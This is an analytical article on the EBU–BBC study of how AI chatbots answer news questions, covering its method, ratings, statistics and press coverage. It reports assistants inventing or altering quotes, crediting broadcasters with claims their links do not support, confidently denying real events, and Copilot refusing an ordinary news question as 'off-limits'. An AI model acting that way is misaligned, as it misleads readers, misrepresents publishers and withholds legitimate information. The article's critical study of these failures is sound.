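# The EBU–BBC study "News Integrity in AI Assistants" (October 2025)

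## What was tested and how

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC of how well AI chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one serious problem in 45% of the answers. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have released newer models since.

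The EBU is an alliance of public service media (PSM), which are broadcasters with a public remit and usually public funding, such as the BBC in Britain or ARD in Germany. It has 115 member organizations in 57 countries. Members' duties vary, and in its *PSM Remit Principles* the EBU declines to define the remit in general, leaving that to each country. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which collects data on how European states govern and fund public broadcasters, describes these broadcasters' role as making good information widely available and supporting public debate.

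An AI assistant here means a chatbot that answers questions in its own words and can search the web. When asked about the news, it typically runs a search, takes material from some of the pages it finds and writes a new text, often with links to those pages. Errors can occur at each step. The search may turn up an old article, the new text may change the article's meaning, and the link may lead to a page on something else. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, a yearly survey, 7% of people used AI assistants for news weekly in 2025. In the 2026 edition, the share was 10% overall and 16% among people under 35, as Advanced Television reported in *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

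### The BBC's first study

The BBC ran the first round alone in December 2024. It asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then rated the answers on criteria including accuracy, attribution, impartiality, context and the treatment of BBC content (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). In one error, Gemini said that Britain's National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit, when it does recommend vaping.

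The BBC published the results in February 2025. Its journalists had found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issue in 91%, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses*. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors. Of the quotes the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% either differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

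Those figures came from one broadcaster working in one language. They could not show whether the assistants treated Czech or Portuguese news any better, or whether the BBC's experience was peculiar to the BBC. The EBU joined a second round to find out, and also to see whether the assistants had improved and to collect examples of their errors from many countries. It coordinated the work and the BBC led it, according to the press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The participants worked in 14 languages:

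| Language | Participating broadcasters |
|---|---|
| English | BBC (United Kingdom), CBC (Canada), DW (Germany), NPR (United States) |
| French | Radio France (France), Radio-Canada (Canada), RTBF (Belgium) |
| German | ARD and ZDF (Germany), SRF (Switzerland) |
| Dutch | NOS/NPO (Netherlands), VRT (Belgium) |
| Swedish | SVT (Sweden), Yle (Finland) |
| Finnish | Yle (Finland) |
| Czech | ČRo (Czechia) |
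| Georgian | GPB (Georgia) |
| Italian | Rai (Italy) |
| Lithuanian | LRT (Lithuania) |
| Norwegian | NRK (Norway) |
| Portuguese | RTP (Portugal) |
| Spanish | RTVE (Spain) |
| Ukrainian | Suspilne (Ukraine) |

Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, rated one set of answers in Finnish and another in Swedish, so the 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of ratings. Nine languages have only one set each. If the assistants did badly in Georgian, the cause could be the language, the amount of Georgian news on the web or how strictly GPB's journalists rated the answers, and the study's design makes it impossible to separate these causes.

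### The questions and the prompt

The project team started with the questions BBC audiences searched for most often, added search data from the EBU, and cut the list to 30 core questions, which every participating broadcaster put to every assistant. The team chose questions that the most broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have material to find, and did not consider difficulty. Some have a short factual answer, such as "Who is the Pope?" or "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" Others call for judgement, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and careful journalists might well disagree about what makes a good answer to them. Broadcasters could also add custom questions on local or national news, but only some did.

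Because the team had so many partners to coordinate, it had to fix the questions further in advance than the BBC had in its first round. The questions therefore covered fewer stories that were still developing when the assistants answered, and the EBU and the BBC acknowledge that assistants struggle with such stories. The team also did not do adversarial testing, in which testers choose or word questions to force mistakes. Both choices probably made the test easier than one built on breaking news or trick questions. However, the team did not use elaborate prompts to get better answers, because it saw little evidence that ordinary users write them.

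Eighteen broadcasters translated the core questions, and the other four asked them in English. Each question went into a new chat and began with a source prefix, an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. NPR's version of one prompt was "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The prefix was meant to make the assistants draw on PSM journalism often enough for the broadcasters to see how their own work was represented. The assistants still used other publishers and websites, and the rating criteria did not penalize them for it. Few readers are likely to begin a question this way, so the answers are not quite the ones the public would have received. The prefix may have affected Gemini's sourcing in particular.

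### The assistants and their answers

The broadcasters used the free consumer version of each assistant on its default settings, since that is probably how most people use them. In its first round, the BBC had used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

| Assistant | BBC's first round (December 2024) | EBU–BBC round (May–June 2025) | Free default on 16 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Enterprise, GPT-4o | Free, GPT-4o | GPT-5 basic |
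| Copilot | Pro, model not specified | Free, no choice of model | "Quick Response" |
| Gemini | Standard, model not specified | Free, 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
| Perplexity | Pro, default model | Free, no choice of model | Default "Search" |

ChatGPT's default model had changed by the time the study came out. The EBU and the BBC do not name the underlying models for Copilot and Perplexity, so no one can repeat those tests exactly. The team also considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, but left them out because Google often showed none for current news questions.

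Many of the broadcasters normally use technical blocks to keep AI companies' software off their websites. They lifted these blocks before the test and restored them afterwards, so a lack of access could not excuse an assistant that misreported a broadcaster's story. This made the test somewhat less realistic, because a blocked assistant has to rely on other publishers or on what its model learned in training. The study did not measure how the answers would have differed with the blocks in place.

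The broadcasters generated the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025 and saved each text with the addresses of its sources. Every set of ratings covered 30 core questions put once to each of four assistants, which gives the number of possible answers:

23 × 30 × 4 = 2,760

Journalists rated 2,709 of the 2,760 answers to the core questions, or 98%. The other 51 were refusals, answers that a broadcaster failed to generate, and answers that went unrated because, for example, a journalist was ill. Each assistant had between 675 and 681 rated answers out of a possible 690. The journalists also rated 353 answers to custom questions, for a total of 3,062. The main percentages use only the core questions, because those were the only ones all the broadcasters asked. The custom questions provided examples and enlarged the BBC's sample for its comparison with the first round.

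The 2,709 answers come from only 30 questions and 23 groups of raters, so one awkward question or one strict newsroom shifts dozens of answers together. The margin of error on the 45% is therefore wider than the roughly two percentage points either way that it would be if the answers were independent.

### The ratings

The team hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists at participating broadcasters who rated the answers, as DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), an article by one of the participants, confirms. The journalists did the rating in June and July 2025, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors they found. Hiding the names protects the ranking of the four assistants from raters' likes and dislikes, though perhaps not completely. Several broadcasters noticed that Copilot tended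 to be brief while ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote longer, more structured answers, so an experienced user might have guessed which was which. The ratings could also still reflect a general distrust of AI, since every rater knew that a machine had written the answers.

The journalists applied five criteria:

- **Accuracy** covered names, numbers and dates, and how an answer described events and the relations between them. The journalists rated direct quotes separately, checking the words against the cited source and the name of the speaker. Only 1,053 answers contained a quote.
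- **Sourcing** meant whether the sources that an assistant provided supported its claims. A direct source is a link to a specific page or item that the reader can open and check, and an answer without any direct source counted as having a significant issue.
- **Opinion versus fact** meant whether an answer made clear what was someone's opinion and what was fact.
- **Editorialization** is an opinion or value judgement that the assistant adds and that is absent from the cited source. Journalists rated it only where an answer used or referred to their own broadcaster's content.
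- **Context** meant enough information, and enough of the relevant perspectives, for a non-expert to understand the answer.

For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The headline percentage counts only significant issues, so the line between "some" and "significant" matters most. For accuracy, "some issues" meant "minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader", and "significant issues" meant "significant inaccuracies that could materially mislead the reader". Because the second definition requires only that an error could mislead, a journalist who can imagine one reader being misled has grounds for the harsher rating. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* made a similar point about the first round, in which even small mistakes counted as significant if they might mislead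 someone.

The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion. An answer with every fact right but no link to a source therefore counts the same as one that names the wrong pope. Serious factual errors appeared in 20% of answers.

The checks on the ratings were fairly thorough. Coordinators at each broadcaster briefed the journalists with written and video material, including examples of "some" and "significant" issues for each question. Journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Afterwards, a team at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue to see whether the evidence was clear and the category correct, and the central team then reviewed all the data. Most of this effort went into the significant ratings, and the EBU and the BBC describe no comparable review of answers that a journalist had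 passed as sound. The checks were therefore better suited to removing wrongly flagged issues than to finding missed errors.

The EBU and BBC also published no measure of agreement between raters. The usual method is to have two people rate the same answers independently and count how often they match, correcting for matches that would occur by chance. Without such a measure, readers can't tell how much of a difference between two broadcasters' results comes from the assistants and how much from the journalists. The overall rate of significant issues is also uncertain. In the BBC's first round, 40% of answers had some issue but no significant one, and a slightly different reading of "materially mislead" could have changed the rating of many of them. The comparison between assistants is more reliable, because the same newsrooms rated all four on the same questions. Measuring agreement would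 have been time-consuming, as the journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check.

The raters and the people who reviewed their work all worked for organizations with a stake in the result. Assistants reuse the broadcasters' journalism and may keep readers away from the broadcasters' websites, and the EBU and the BBC want publishers to have more control over that use. DW's page about the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, quotes its director general, Barbara Massing, who used the findings to call for regulation and for "creators to have a fair share in the returns generated by their content". This interest could make a journalist quicker to call an error significant, and it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether it did. The journalists were also unusually well placed to catch certain errors, since someone at Radio France is more likely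 than an outside rater to notice that an assistant has changed the words of a Radio France programme.

The study did not include human-written answers for comparison. A journalist could have answered the 30 questions in a few paragraphs each, and the raters could have marked those answers alongside the AI assistants' without knowing which were which. Without this baseline, it is unclear how far below 45% a competent newsroom would have scored on the same scale. The EBU and the BBC accept that all media organizations occasionally make errors of the kinds they counted, but stress that newsrooms have established ways of acknowledging and correcting them.

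## What the journalists' ratings show

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, or 81% when "some issues" ratings are included. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, followed by accuracy and missing context. The table below uses the EBU and BBC's raw counts for each assistant where they gave no percentage.

| Answers with significant issues | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
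|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any criterion | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |
| General accuracy, without quotes | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotes | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion versus fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialization | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

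The percentages for the criteria add up to more than 45% because many answers had several issues. The rows for direct quotes and editorialization are based on fewer answers than the rest, 1,053 and 2,221 respectively.

Gemini has a large effect on the totals. Of the 848 answers with a significant sourcing issue, 483 came from Gemini, and without it the share falls from 31% to 18%. To see what happens to the headline figure, one can multiply each remaining assistant's percentage by its number of rated answers:

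0.36 × 678 + 0.37 × 675 + 0.30 × 681 ≈ 698

The three assistants other than Gemini had a serious problem in 698 of their 2,034 answers, or about 34%. Including Gemini raises the headline figure by about eleven percentage points.

### Gemini's sourcing

Gemini came last almost entirely because of its sourcing. Only about 30 of its 675 answers had a significant issue on another criterion but none on sourcing.

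Gemini gave no direct source in 42% of its answers, which automatically counted as a significant issue. In 54% of Gemini's answers, journalists noted an incorrect or unverifiable claim about where the information came from, compared with no more than 4% for any other assistant. Many Gemini answers had both problems, naming a broadcaster as the source without linking to anything.

For example, the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini on 3 June 2025 how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini credited "CBC News reports" with the claim that climate change had contributed significantly to the conditions for the fires, and introduced its list of causes with "according to CBC News". The link for the first claim led to NPR, the American broadcaster, and none of the five sources was from CBC. CBC's journalists could find the statements only in interviews with experts. The claim about climate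 change may well be correct, but a reader would take it for CBC's own position and would have no CBC source to check it against.

The automatic rule explains much, but not all, of Gemini's 72%. Some 284 of its answers had no direct source. About 200 others had a link but still had a significant sourcing issue. Those made up 30% of all Gemini's answers and about half of its answers with a link. ChatGPT's rate was 24% with its answers without links included, so Gemini would probably have come last on sourcing even under a more lenient rule.

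How much a missing link matters depends on the question. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini responded that the answer was widely known and needed no link to a NOS article. The EBU and the BBC present this as over-confidence, though plenty of readers would agree that the answer needs no link. A link matters more for a death toll, because without one the reader can't tell whether the number is a day or two months old.

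The EBU and the BBC suggest that their source prefix may have caused the false attributions, because Gemini followed the instruction to use a broadcaster's sources in its wording but not in its links. Gemini's reply to a question from NPR fits this explanation. It announced a breakdown "drawing from NPR sources" and then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. However, the other three assistants received the same prefix and rarely did this, so the prefix can't be the whole cause. It may have affected Gemini more than the others. The study didn't test this by asking the same questions without the prefix. People who name no broadcaster in their question would probably see fewer false attributions than the 54% suggests.

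The prefix is a less convincing explanation for the missing links, since asking an assistant to use certain sources gives it no reason to leave them out. *AI lies!*, an opinion article on the German start-up news site Startbase, offers another explanation. The free versions of the assistants do not always run a web search, and an answer that comes only from a model's training has no page to link to. This could well be what happened with Gemini, but the EBU and the BBC did not report which answers involved a search. The free versions of the other assistants left out links less often. Given the automatic rule, at most 24% of ChatGPT's answers and 15% of Copilot's and Perplexity's can have lacked a link.

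### Accuracy

Excluding quotes, Gemini had the fewest answers rated as having significant accuracy issues, with 94 of 675, or 14%. The difference from Perplexity's 16% is small enough to be due to chance. Gemini did worst on quotes, though, and when they are included, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer one of them for accuracy, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of six models on multiple-choice news questions in February 2026.

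Outdated information was one of the most common problems. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but between 28 and 30 May three assistants still answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis:

- **ChatGPT**, asked in Swedish by Yle, described Francis as the current leader of the Church. One of its links led to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which has nothing to do with the question.
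- **Gemini**, asked in Dutch by NOS, named Francis without giving a source and advised the reader to search NOS's website for articles about him.
- **Copilot**, also asked by NOS, named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer, citing Dutch Wikipedia for both.

Old training data could explain Gemini's answer, but it can't fully explain Copilot's, which contained the up-to-date fact and contradicted it. Similarly, in May 2025 Gemini answered a question from Radio France as if Donald Trump's re-election were only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

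Other errors concerned the law. Perplexity told the Czech broadcaster ČRo that surrogacy is prohibited in Czechia, but Czech law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law applied to selling and supplying them.

The journalists also gave the harshest rating to subtler errors. In answer to a custom question, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, a British man who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal. The BBC's journalist called this materially inaccurate and unfair to the police. An editor who would have to handle the complaint could reasonably take that view, but many readers would not consider the error as serious as naming a dead pope as the current one.

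Some of the quotes were invented. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included quotes from the Unite union and the city council that were not in the cited articles. Perplexity also reworded a real quote, though the meaning barely changed. Unite's general secretary had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000", but the answer quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions".

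### Context, opinion and editorialization

Copilot did worst on context, with significant issues in 157 of its 675 answers. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied in three sentences. It wrote that outbreaks in mammals had doubled in a year, called this worrying, and pointed the reader to a page of Bing search results for RTBF. The answer left out how the virus spreads and whether people can catch it.

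The EBU and the BBC did not publish the length of the answers, so this explanation rests on the journalists' impressions, though several broadcasters had the same impression. Copilot had the fewest problems with quotes, which it seldom used. Its 18% on general accuracy was no better than average, although short answers make fewer claims and so might be expected to contain fewer errors.

Longer answers could also leave out something essential. ChatGPT told VRT, the Flemish broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would conclude that climate change intensified 11% of the events studied, when the correct figure is 86%.

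The assistants did much better at separating opinion from fact, and each had significant issues in 6% to 8% of its answers. In one case, Copilot told ČRo as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.

Journalists found significant editorialization in 141 of the 2,221 answers that used or referred to their broadcaster's content, and 64 of these came from Gemini. An answer from Perplexity to the German broadcaster ZDF included the claim that Trump had calculated tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", but neither of the ZDF articles it cited used that description. This is a particular concern for public broadcasters because readers may mistake an opinion in the answer for the broadcaster's own.

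### The hardest and easiest questions

The EBU and the BBC also compared the 30 core questions, leaving sourcing out so that missing links would not hide differences in the content of the answers. They published the six questions with the highest rates of significant issues and the six with the lowest:

| Highest rates | Share of answers | Lowest rates | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump is starting a trade war | 48% | Number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
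| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's origins | 14% |
| Reason for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | Reason NASA astronauts were stuck in space | 16% |
| Trump's method of calculating tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's avoidance of suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's wish to buy Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is getting better | 38% | Whether Türkiye is in the EU | 18% |

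Each question has only about 90 rated answers, so the order within each column means little, but the gap between the columns is too large to be chance. The EBU and the BBC think the assistants struggled with fast-changing stories, complicated timelines, detailed figures, and subjects where opinions need clear attribution. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and the questions differ in too many ways to test it.

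The Myanmar question is a good example because it has a factual answer and the earthquake was already two months old. Several assistants mentioned an early United States Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. This range came from a forecasting model, and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE noted that the model had given only a 35% probability of a death toll within it. Perplexity told the Italian broadcaster Rai that the figures had not been officially confirmed, as if they were a provisional count.

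The assistants failed a fair number of times even on easy questions. Often they got the basic answer right but made mistakes in the details they added. When ZDF asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity included a quote the answer didn't need, saying that the membership criteria "remain unmet". The European Parliament had actually said that they were "not up for negotiation".

These figures also help with a number that the EBU and the BBC did not publish, namely the share of all answers with a significant issue on something other than sourcing. The 12 published percentages add up to 354. Each of the other 18 questions must lie between 18% and 38%, or it would have appeared in the table. Since all the questions have about the same number of answers, the average must lie between

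(354 + 18 × 18) / 30 ≈ 23% and (354 + 18 × 38) / 30 ≈ 35%.

Roughly a quarter to a third of answers had a serious problem with their content, as distinct from their sourcing.

### Do assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time"?

The EBU headlined its press release with the claim that AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time, but the ratings do not support this. The 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing link. An answer that comes from a model's training and cites no article may be hard to check, but it does not misrepresent anyone's journalism. On its page for the study, the EBU more accurately reports that almost half of answers had "at least one significant issue", but it also writes there that AI "routinely misrepresents news content".

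The study includes a direct measure of misrepresentation. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% introduced significant inaccuracies into it, including altered or invented quotes. This is a third of the headline figure, but it leaves out opinions presented as facts and editorial comments that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. The EBU and the BBC counted 107 answers with a significant issue of the first kind involving a participant's content, and 141 of the second. Counting all three problems, as if no answer had more than one, gives an upper limit of about 26%.

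A broader definition of misrepresentation could also include answers like Gemini's on the Los Angeles fires, which name a broadcaster as the source of something it may never have published. Claims such as "According to GPB", with no link to support them, appeared in 15% of answers. Nobody has published a figure that combines all these problems without counting some answers twice, so the overall rate of misrepresentation is unknown and depends on the definition. A fair headline would have been that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and nearly a third of all answers had a significant issue with sourcing.

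Much of the press repeated the stronger version or went beyond it. DW, which took part in the study, used the EBU's wording. Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025) said that assistants misrepresented the news in nearly half their responses. The headline of Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* presented the figure as an error rate, which is even further from what the journalists measured. Pew Research Center wrote in its newsletter that assistants "often misrepresent" news, but described the 45% correctly. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) broke the number down by type of issue and mentioned that Gemini's sourcing figure included answers with no sources.

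Reuters also reported that ChatGPT had named Francis as pope "several months after his death". ChatGPT gave that answer on 28 May, about five weeks after he died. Reuters' error is small, but a strict rater could have marked an assistant down for a similar one.

A Startbase author complained that German media had turned the result into "AI lies", and argued that free versions without a guaranteed web search were bound to give outdated answers and weak sources. The complaint about the coverage is fair, and so is the author's point that a missing source differs from a false statement. The argument about free versions is weaker, because the EBU and the BBC set out to test what most people use, and some of the outdated answers cited pages with the correct information. The author's conclusion that the study is really about user errors is hard to accept, since someone who asks who the pope is and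 gets the wrong name has not used the product incorrectly.

Reuters asked the companies for comment, but on the day of publication it could quote only their earlier statements. Google had said that it welcomes feedback on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were working to reduce hallucinations (false information that a model makes up). Perplexity claimed on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes had 93.9% factual accuracy, but the journalists had not tested that mode. In these statements, none of the companies disputed the ratings or addressed Gemini's missing links.

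## How the results compare over time, between broadcasters and with other tests

### The BBC's two rounds

Only the BBC rated the assistants twice, so only its results can show whether they improved between December 2024 and early summer 2025. Its journalists rated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, when about half the answers were to custom questions. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%.

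The EBU and the BBC published no margins of error for this comparison. The last column of the table below adds approximate 95% intervals, calculated from their percentages. For the overall rate, the calculation is:

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 362 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 237) ≈ 0.14 ± 0.08

| BBC answers with significant issues | December 2024 | May–June 2025 | Fall in points | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
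| On any criterion | 51% | 37% | 14 | 6 to 22 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 6 | −1 to 13 |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 9 | 3 to 15 |
| Opinion versus fact | 12% | 3% | 9 | 5 to 13 |

The fall in accuracy issues could be due to chance, because its interval includes zero. The other three changes are unlikely to be due to chance. As with the 45%, the true margins of error are probably somewhat wider, because the answers are not independent.

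The changes between the two rounds varied by assistant. The share of Gemini's answers with accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%, and the share with context issues fell from 36% to 5%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate. The share of Copilot's answers with sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10%. These percentages are rough because each assistant had only about 60 answers in the second round.

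Gemini's rate of sourcing issues stayed at about 47%, even though it had almost stopped leaving out links in answers to the BBC. The number of answers to the BBC without a direct source fell from 25 in the first round, most of them from Gemini, to one in the second. Nearly all of Gemini's remaining sourcing issues with the BBC must therefore have been in answers that included a link.

Even the overall fall of 14 points is hard to interpret, because the BBC switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

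The questions also changed to cover fewer developing stories, which probably had the opposite effect. Excluding sourcing, the rates for the easiest and hardest core questions were 9% and 48%. If a fifth of the questions in a test changed from the hardest kind to the easiest, the rate would fall by about 8 percentage points without any change in the assistants.

Gemini's results are the most comparable over time, because the BBC did not switch from a paid version to a free one. Gemini also improved most on accuracy. If easier questions were the only cause, ChatGPT and Perplexity would have improved too, unless their free versions were worse by enough to cancel the gain. Some of Gemini's improvement is therefore probably real, but how much the four assistants improved overall is unknown.

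### Differences between broadcasters and languages

The results varied widely between the 23 sets of ratings:

| Answers with significant issues | All sets | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any criterion | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Direct quotes | 12% | 2% | 25% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion versus fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
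| Editorialization | 6% | 2% | 15% |

Each set has about 120 answers to core questions. If every broadcaster had the same underlying rate of 45%, chance would still move their results by about 9 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 120) ≈ 0.09

Nearly all the sets would then fall between 36% and 54%. The lowest and highest are far outside this range, so the differences between broadcasters are real. Possible causes include language, the supply of news and the strictness of the raters. The EBU and the BBC also mention how a broadcaster's website is built.

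The wording of the prompts also varied. Radio-Canada asked the assistants to prioritize its sources and named two of its news services. RTBF told them to use rtbf.be, without adding "where possible". These differences could affect how often an assistant credits the broadcaster, even when both newsrooms work in French.

Results for each broadcaster would help to separate the causes. For example, ARD, ZDF and SRF all worked in German, so a large gap between them would suggest a cause other than language. The study gives only the lowest and highest values, without naming the broadcasters.

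Missing links are easier to compare because checking whether an answer contains a web address takes no judgement. The EBU and the BBC found that answers in English were significantly less likely to lack a direct source. They suggest that English dominates the models' training data, which may make English pages easier for the assistants to find. The BBC's website or prompts could also be part of the explanation, since the BBC supplied 237 of the 597 answers in English (40%) and only one of those 237 had no direct source.

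Gemini's better results with the BBC help explain why 37% of answers to the BBC had a significant issue, compared with 45% across the study. About half of Gemini's answers to the BBC had such an issue, compared with 76% of its answers to core questions overall. Gemini gave about a quarter of the answers, so this gap accounts for six or seven of the eight percentage points between the two totals.

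Assistants may also give different answers to people in different countries. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that it mainly targeted Canada and Mexico. Perplexity answered VRT, in Belgium, that it mainly targeted the European Union. The EBU and the BBC present this as different "facts" for different users, but the answers came from two different assistants, and each prompt asked for a local broadcaster's sources. A fair test would put the same question to one assistant in both languages, without asking for a particular broadcaster's sources.

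Later research found that the chance of an assistant's answer containing disinformation can depend on the language of the question. Euronews (2026) reported on a January study by the Policy Genome project, which asked Western, Russian and Chinese models seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, such as whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Seven questions are too few to give a reliable rate, and they show little about how assistants handle ordinary news in languages such as Czech or Portuguese.

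### Refusals

The assistants refused to answer 17 of the 3,113 core and custom questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in that round, and the BBC recorded one refusal in the second, from Copilot. The Reuters Institute's earlier *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, on the 2024 British general election, found that Gemini often declined to answer election questions, while ChatGPT generally answered and was correct 78% of the time.

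NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, found a much larger change in its regular tests of whether chatbots repeat false claims spreading online. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024 but answered every prompt a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. According to NewsGuard, chatbots that search the web answer more questions but make more mistakes as a result.

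The increase is smaller among the prompts that the chatbots answered. In 2024 they repeated a false claim in 26% of their answers (18 of every 69), and that rate then rose by about a third. If the other answers all rejected the false claim, the share of prompts with a correct response also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the change was good for users depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

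A low refusal rate can be an improvement, because some refusals are of no use to the reader. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, Copilot responded that the topic was "off-limits". NRK considered the case one of Norway's biggest stories of the past year.

Overconfident answers are the more serious problem. Gemini told both Yle and the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it was a mistake to think NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, and suggested that the user might have been thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The EBU and the BBC cite research in which OpenAI argues that models guess because the usual tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting uncertainty.

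### Newer tests on ordinary news questions

When the EBU released the study, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). By early December 2026, the EBU and BBC had not published another round. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The method is hard to repeat often because journalists have to check every answer by hand.

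The closest newer test is NewsBench, which Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, launched in May 2026. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts on subjects such as politics, healthcare and the economy to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers. AI models rated the answers, after the company had adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. According to *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

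These figures count any verifiable error, including a share price that is off by a few dollars. The EBU and BBC's 20% for accuracy counts only significant issues. A closer match is the share of answers in their study with either "some" or "significant" issues of general accuracy, which was 48% based on the raw counts (1,304 of 2,709). For ChatGPT, it was 51%.

These results don't show that ChatGPT's error rate fell from 51% to 9% in a year, because the questions were different and journalists who spend hours on an answer may notice faults that an AI judge misses. Forum AI's judges also disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's 9% error rate. NewsBench is better evidence of differences between the four chatbots, because the same judges rated all of them on the same prompts.

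Forum AI's headline figure, like the EBU–BBC study's 45%, combines several kinds of fault and is not a rate of factual errors. Forum AI found that 90% of answers about the American midterm elections had a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor choice of sources. Nearly 36% had a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). More than half of all the election answers therefore failed only on bias or sources.

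Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots' answers changed over time, which the EBU and the BBC could not. It put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated the answers on five criteria, including consistency. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

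The broadcasters in the study asked each assistant each question only once, so an assistant that answered wrongly might have answered correctly the next day, or the reverse. This matters little for a total based on 2,709 answers, but it is a reason not to judge an assistant by a single example.

### Tests on false claims and propaganda

Most other tests use questions about falsehoods that someone is actively spreading, and they can rank the same products very differently. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Perplexity repeated false claims in 47% of its answers, the second-highest rate of the ten chatbots, and Gemini in 17%, one of the two lowest. A few months earlier, journalists in the EBU–BBC study had rated Perplexity best and Gemini worst. Gemini lost most of its points for sourcing, which NewsGuard's measure of repeated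 falsehoods does not cover.

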